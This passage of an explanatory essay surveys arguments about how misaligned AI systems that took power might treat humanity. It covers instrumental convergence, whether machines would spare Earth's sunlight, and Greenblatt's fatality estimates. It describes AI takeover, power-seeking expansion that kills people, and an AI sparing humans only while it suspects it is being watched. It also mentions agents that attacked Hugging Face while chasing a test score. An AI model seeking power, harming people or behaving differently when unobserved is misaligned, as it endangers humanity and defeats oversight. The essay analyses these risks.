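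The argument also assumes that more resources always help, which is doubtful for a goal that can be completed. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain it counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check again. But the benefit of checking shrinks quickly. If the first check leaves a one-in-a-million chance of error and the second leaves one in a billion, a third check is worth less than a billionth of the goal. An AI that valued a human city at even a hundred-millionth of its goal would not destroy the city for a third check. Bostrom accepts that the AI would keep checking only if it didn't have to give up anything else it values.

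By contrast, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value the billionth tonne of steel as much as the first, so a slight concern for people would always have to outweigh a large gain. Much of the dispute over whether machines would spare the Earth depends on which kind of goal they would have.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about people, or so much about something else, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems he examines show this.

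Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is a fair reply to stories in which a machine follows a badly worded order literally because it understands nothing else, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were only trying to do well on a test.

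*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is often of little use for prediction. A fortune and a seat in government are different kinds of power, and nobody can predict which an agent will choose without knowing its goals. Absolute control is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and machines that already ran the world would be such agents. Tarsney's argument assumes that these agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of the usual arguments that they must.

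### Would machines spare the Earth a little sunlight?

Some optimists expect machines to leave the Earth alone because space has far more resources. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth and lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) answers the argument that a superintelligence would spare Earth because Earth needs so little of the Sun's light. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to about $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he won't without a reason. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to let that sunlight through, however little energy it would give up.

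Trading work for sunlight with the machines could protect people as long as they were able to defend themselves, but not for long after that. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the law assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that a country's work is worth more than its land. When cars replaced horses, it was not always profitable to keep feeding the horses. If a field feeds people whose work is worth $1,000 a year to the machines, but would be worth $10,000 a year under solar panels, the machines gain more by taking the field. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise find that an AI trades only while it gains more from trade than from force.

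An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI wanted so little would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one, and that even an AI that wanted to avoid effort might build a harder-working successor to do its work. This argument is convincing while many companies are building AI, but less so after a takeover, when the machines in charge could stop anyone from building a more ambitious rival.

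Yudkowsky argues only that the size of the Solar System can't protect people from machines that don't care about them, which is a narrower claim than the essay's title suggests. People wouldn't need a large Solar System if the machines did care. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food takes far more.

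### Reasons to keep people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees that machines with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he argues that the machines would probably have some small reason to keep people alive, and that it would often be enough. He estimates that doing so would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the machines planned to use the stars for ten billion years, a year's delay would take up about one ten-billionth of that time.

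Training might leave an AI with a slight concern for people. A reader of the notes gave an example, though he thought it very unlikely, of an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so, far more than the one star in the Solar System. But if sparing people meant giving up a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars, this AI would kill everyone. Even one part in ten billion of the available resources could be an enormous loss in absolute terms, so a slight concern is enough only if the value the AI places on other things levels off as it gets more of them.

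The AI might also spare people because someone else would reward it for doing so. For example, it might one day meet aliens who would have wanted humans to survive. Greenblatt also considers "acausal trade", in which two parties that can never communicate each predict what the other wants and act on the prediction. A civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could do something our AI would want, expecting our AI to protect humans in return. Nobody knows whether such beings exist, or whether an AI would care about a reward given somewhere it could never see.

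Finally, an AI might suspect that it was living in a simulation that more powerful beings had built to see how it treats people. If it put the chance of this at one in a million, and thought that passing the test would gain it a thousandth of everything it could otherwise hope for, sparing people would be worth a billionth of that total, ten times what it would lose by a year's delay. But the AI would have no idea what the builders wanted, and they might reward speed instead of mercy. Bostrom also thought that an AI's reasons would depend on which kinds of simulation it considered likely.

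### Why expansion would probably start on Earth

*On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so the Earth is a tiny part of what machines could eventually use. But the mines, chip factories, power stations and rockets are all on Earth, and Bostrom expected machines to colonise their home planet before nearby planets.

Machines would sacrifice much more growth by leaving the Earth alone at the start of their expansion than by doing so later. If an economy that doubles every year lost three years setting up on the Moon, it would be an eighth as large as one that had grown on Earth from the start. That delay hardly matters over billions of years, but an AI with rivals might not survive being an eighth of their size. People could therefore be in more danger in the early years of expansion than later, when machines were building around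 the Sun.

Greenblatt lists an industrial race of this kind among the reasons why a slight concern for people might not save them. The others are impatience and neglect, since even capable organisations often never get round to their smallest priorities. Rapid growth could also happen if only some of the machines wanted it, unless the rest stopped them or they all agreed on a limit. The planet could become uninhabitable in this way after humans were gradually disempowered, even if no single system chose that result.

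In the meantime, people would share the Earth with a growing machine economy. They might do well at first, while the machines still needed human workers. Later, solar panels would compete with farms for land and waste heat would build up, perhaps within about fifteen years if data centres' power use doubled every year.

### How many people would die

Greenblatt separates the deaths by cause. The figures below apply only if misaligned AI systems have already taken effectively all power, so they don't measure how likely a takeover is.

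| Cause | Chance of human extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The fight for control, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| Side effects of industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average, including in extinction |

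Greenblatt's averages cover very different outcomes, so he isn't predicting that half of humanity would die. In the fight for control, for example, the machines might kill almost nobody or most people. He expects weaker machines to kill more people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. Failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could add to the deaths.

He starts his estimate for industrial expansion with an 85 percent chance that the machines have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He puts the chance that a slight reason isn't enough at 20 percent, which leaves people with roughly a 70 percent chance of surviving. He then lowers the risk a little, because the machines might care a great deal about people or might not want to expand quickly, to reach a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

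The reader who imagined the AI with points put the chance that it would have even a slight reason to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If 12 percent replaces 85 in the first step of Greenblatt's calculation, that step gives people only about a 10 percent chance of surviving the expansion. Neither man has data for this number, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. Another commenter, in a discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, also put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50 percent than 99, but this is another informal guess and adds little.

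### From extinction to survival without power

People could survive even if the Earth became uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks that machines with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Or they might keep people only as brain emulations, which he calls uploads.

| End state | Condition of the Earth | Greenblatt's guess at the share of the machines' long-run resources it would cost |
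|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Probably stripped or too hot | None |
| People live on only as uploads | Possibly destroyed | About a trillionth, perhaps less |
| People live in shelters | Uninhabitable outside | More than uploads, less than saving the Earth |
| People live on a preserved Earth | Habitable | Probably less than a billionth |

Greenblatt counts an upload as survival only if the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. In his view, rewiring people to approve of everything the machines do counts as killing them. He thinks some outcomes could be worse than death, such as an AI hurting people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them, but he considers this unlikely.

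In all these outcomes people would have lost power, and their safety would depend on why the machines kept them alive. An AI that valued people for their own sake would have a lasting reason to protect them. One that kept them as workers or allies would lose its reason when it no longer needed their help. One that spared them out of fear that it was being watched might change its mind if it became convinced that it wasn't.
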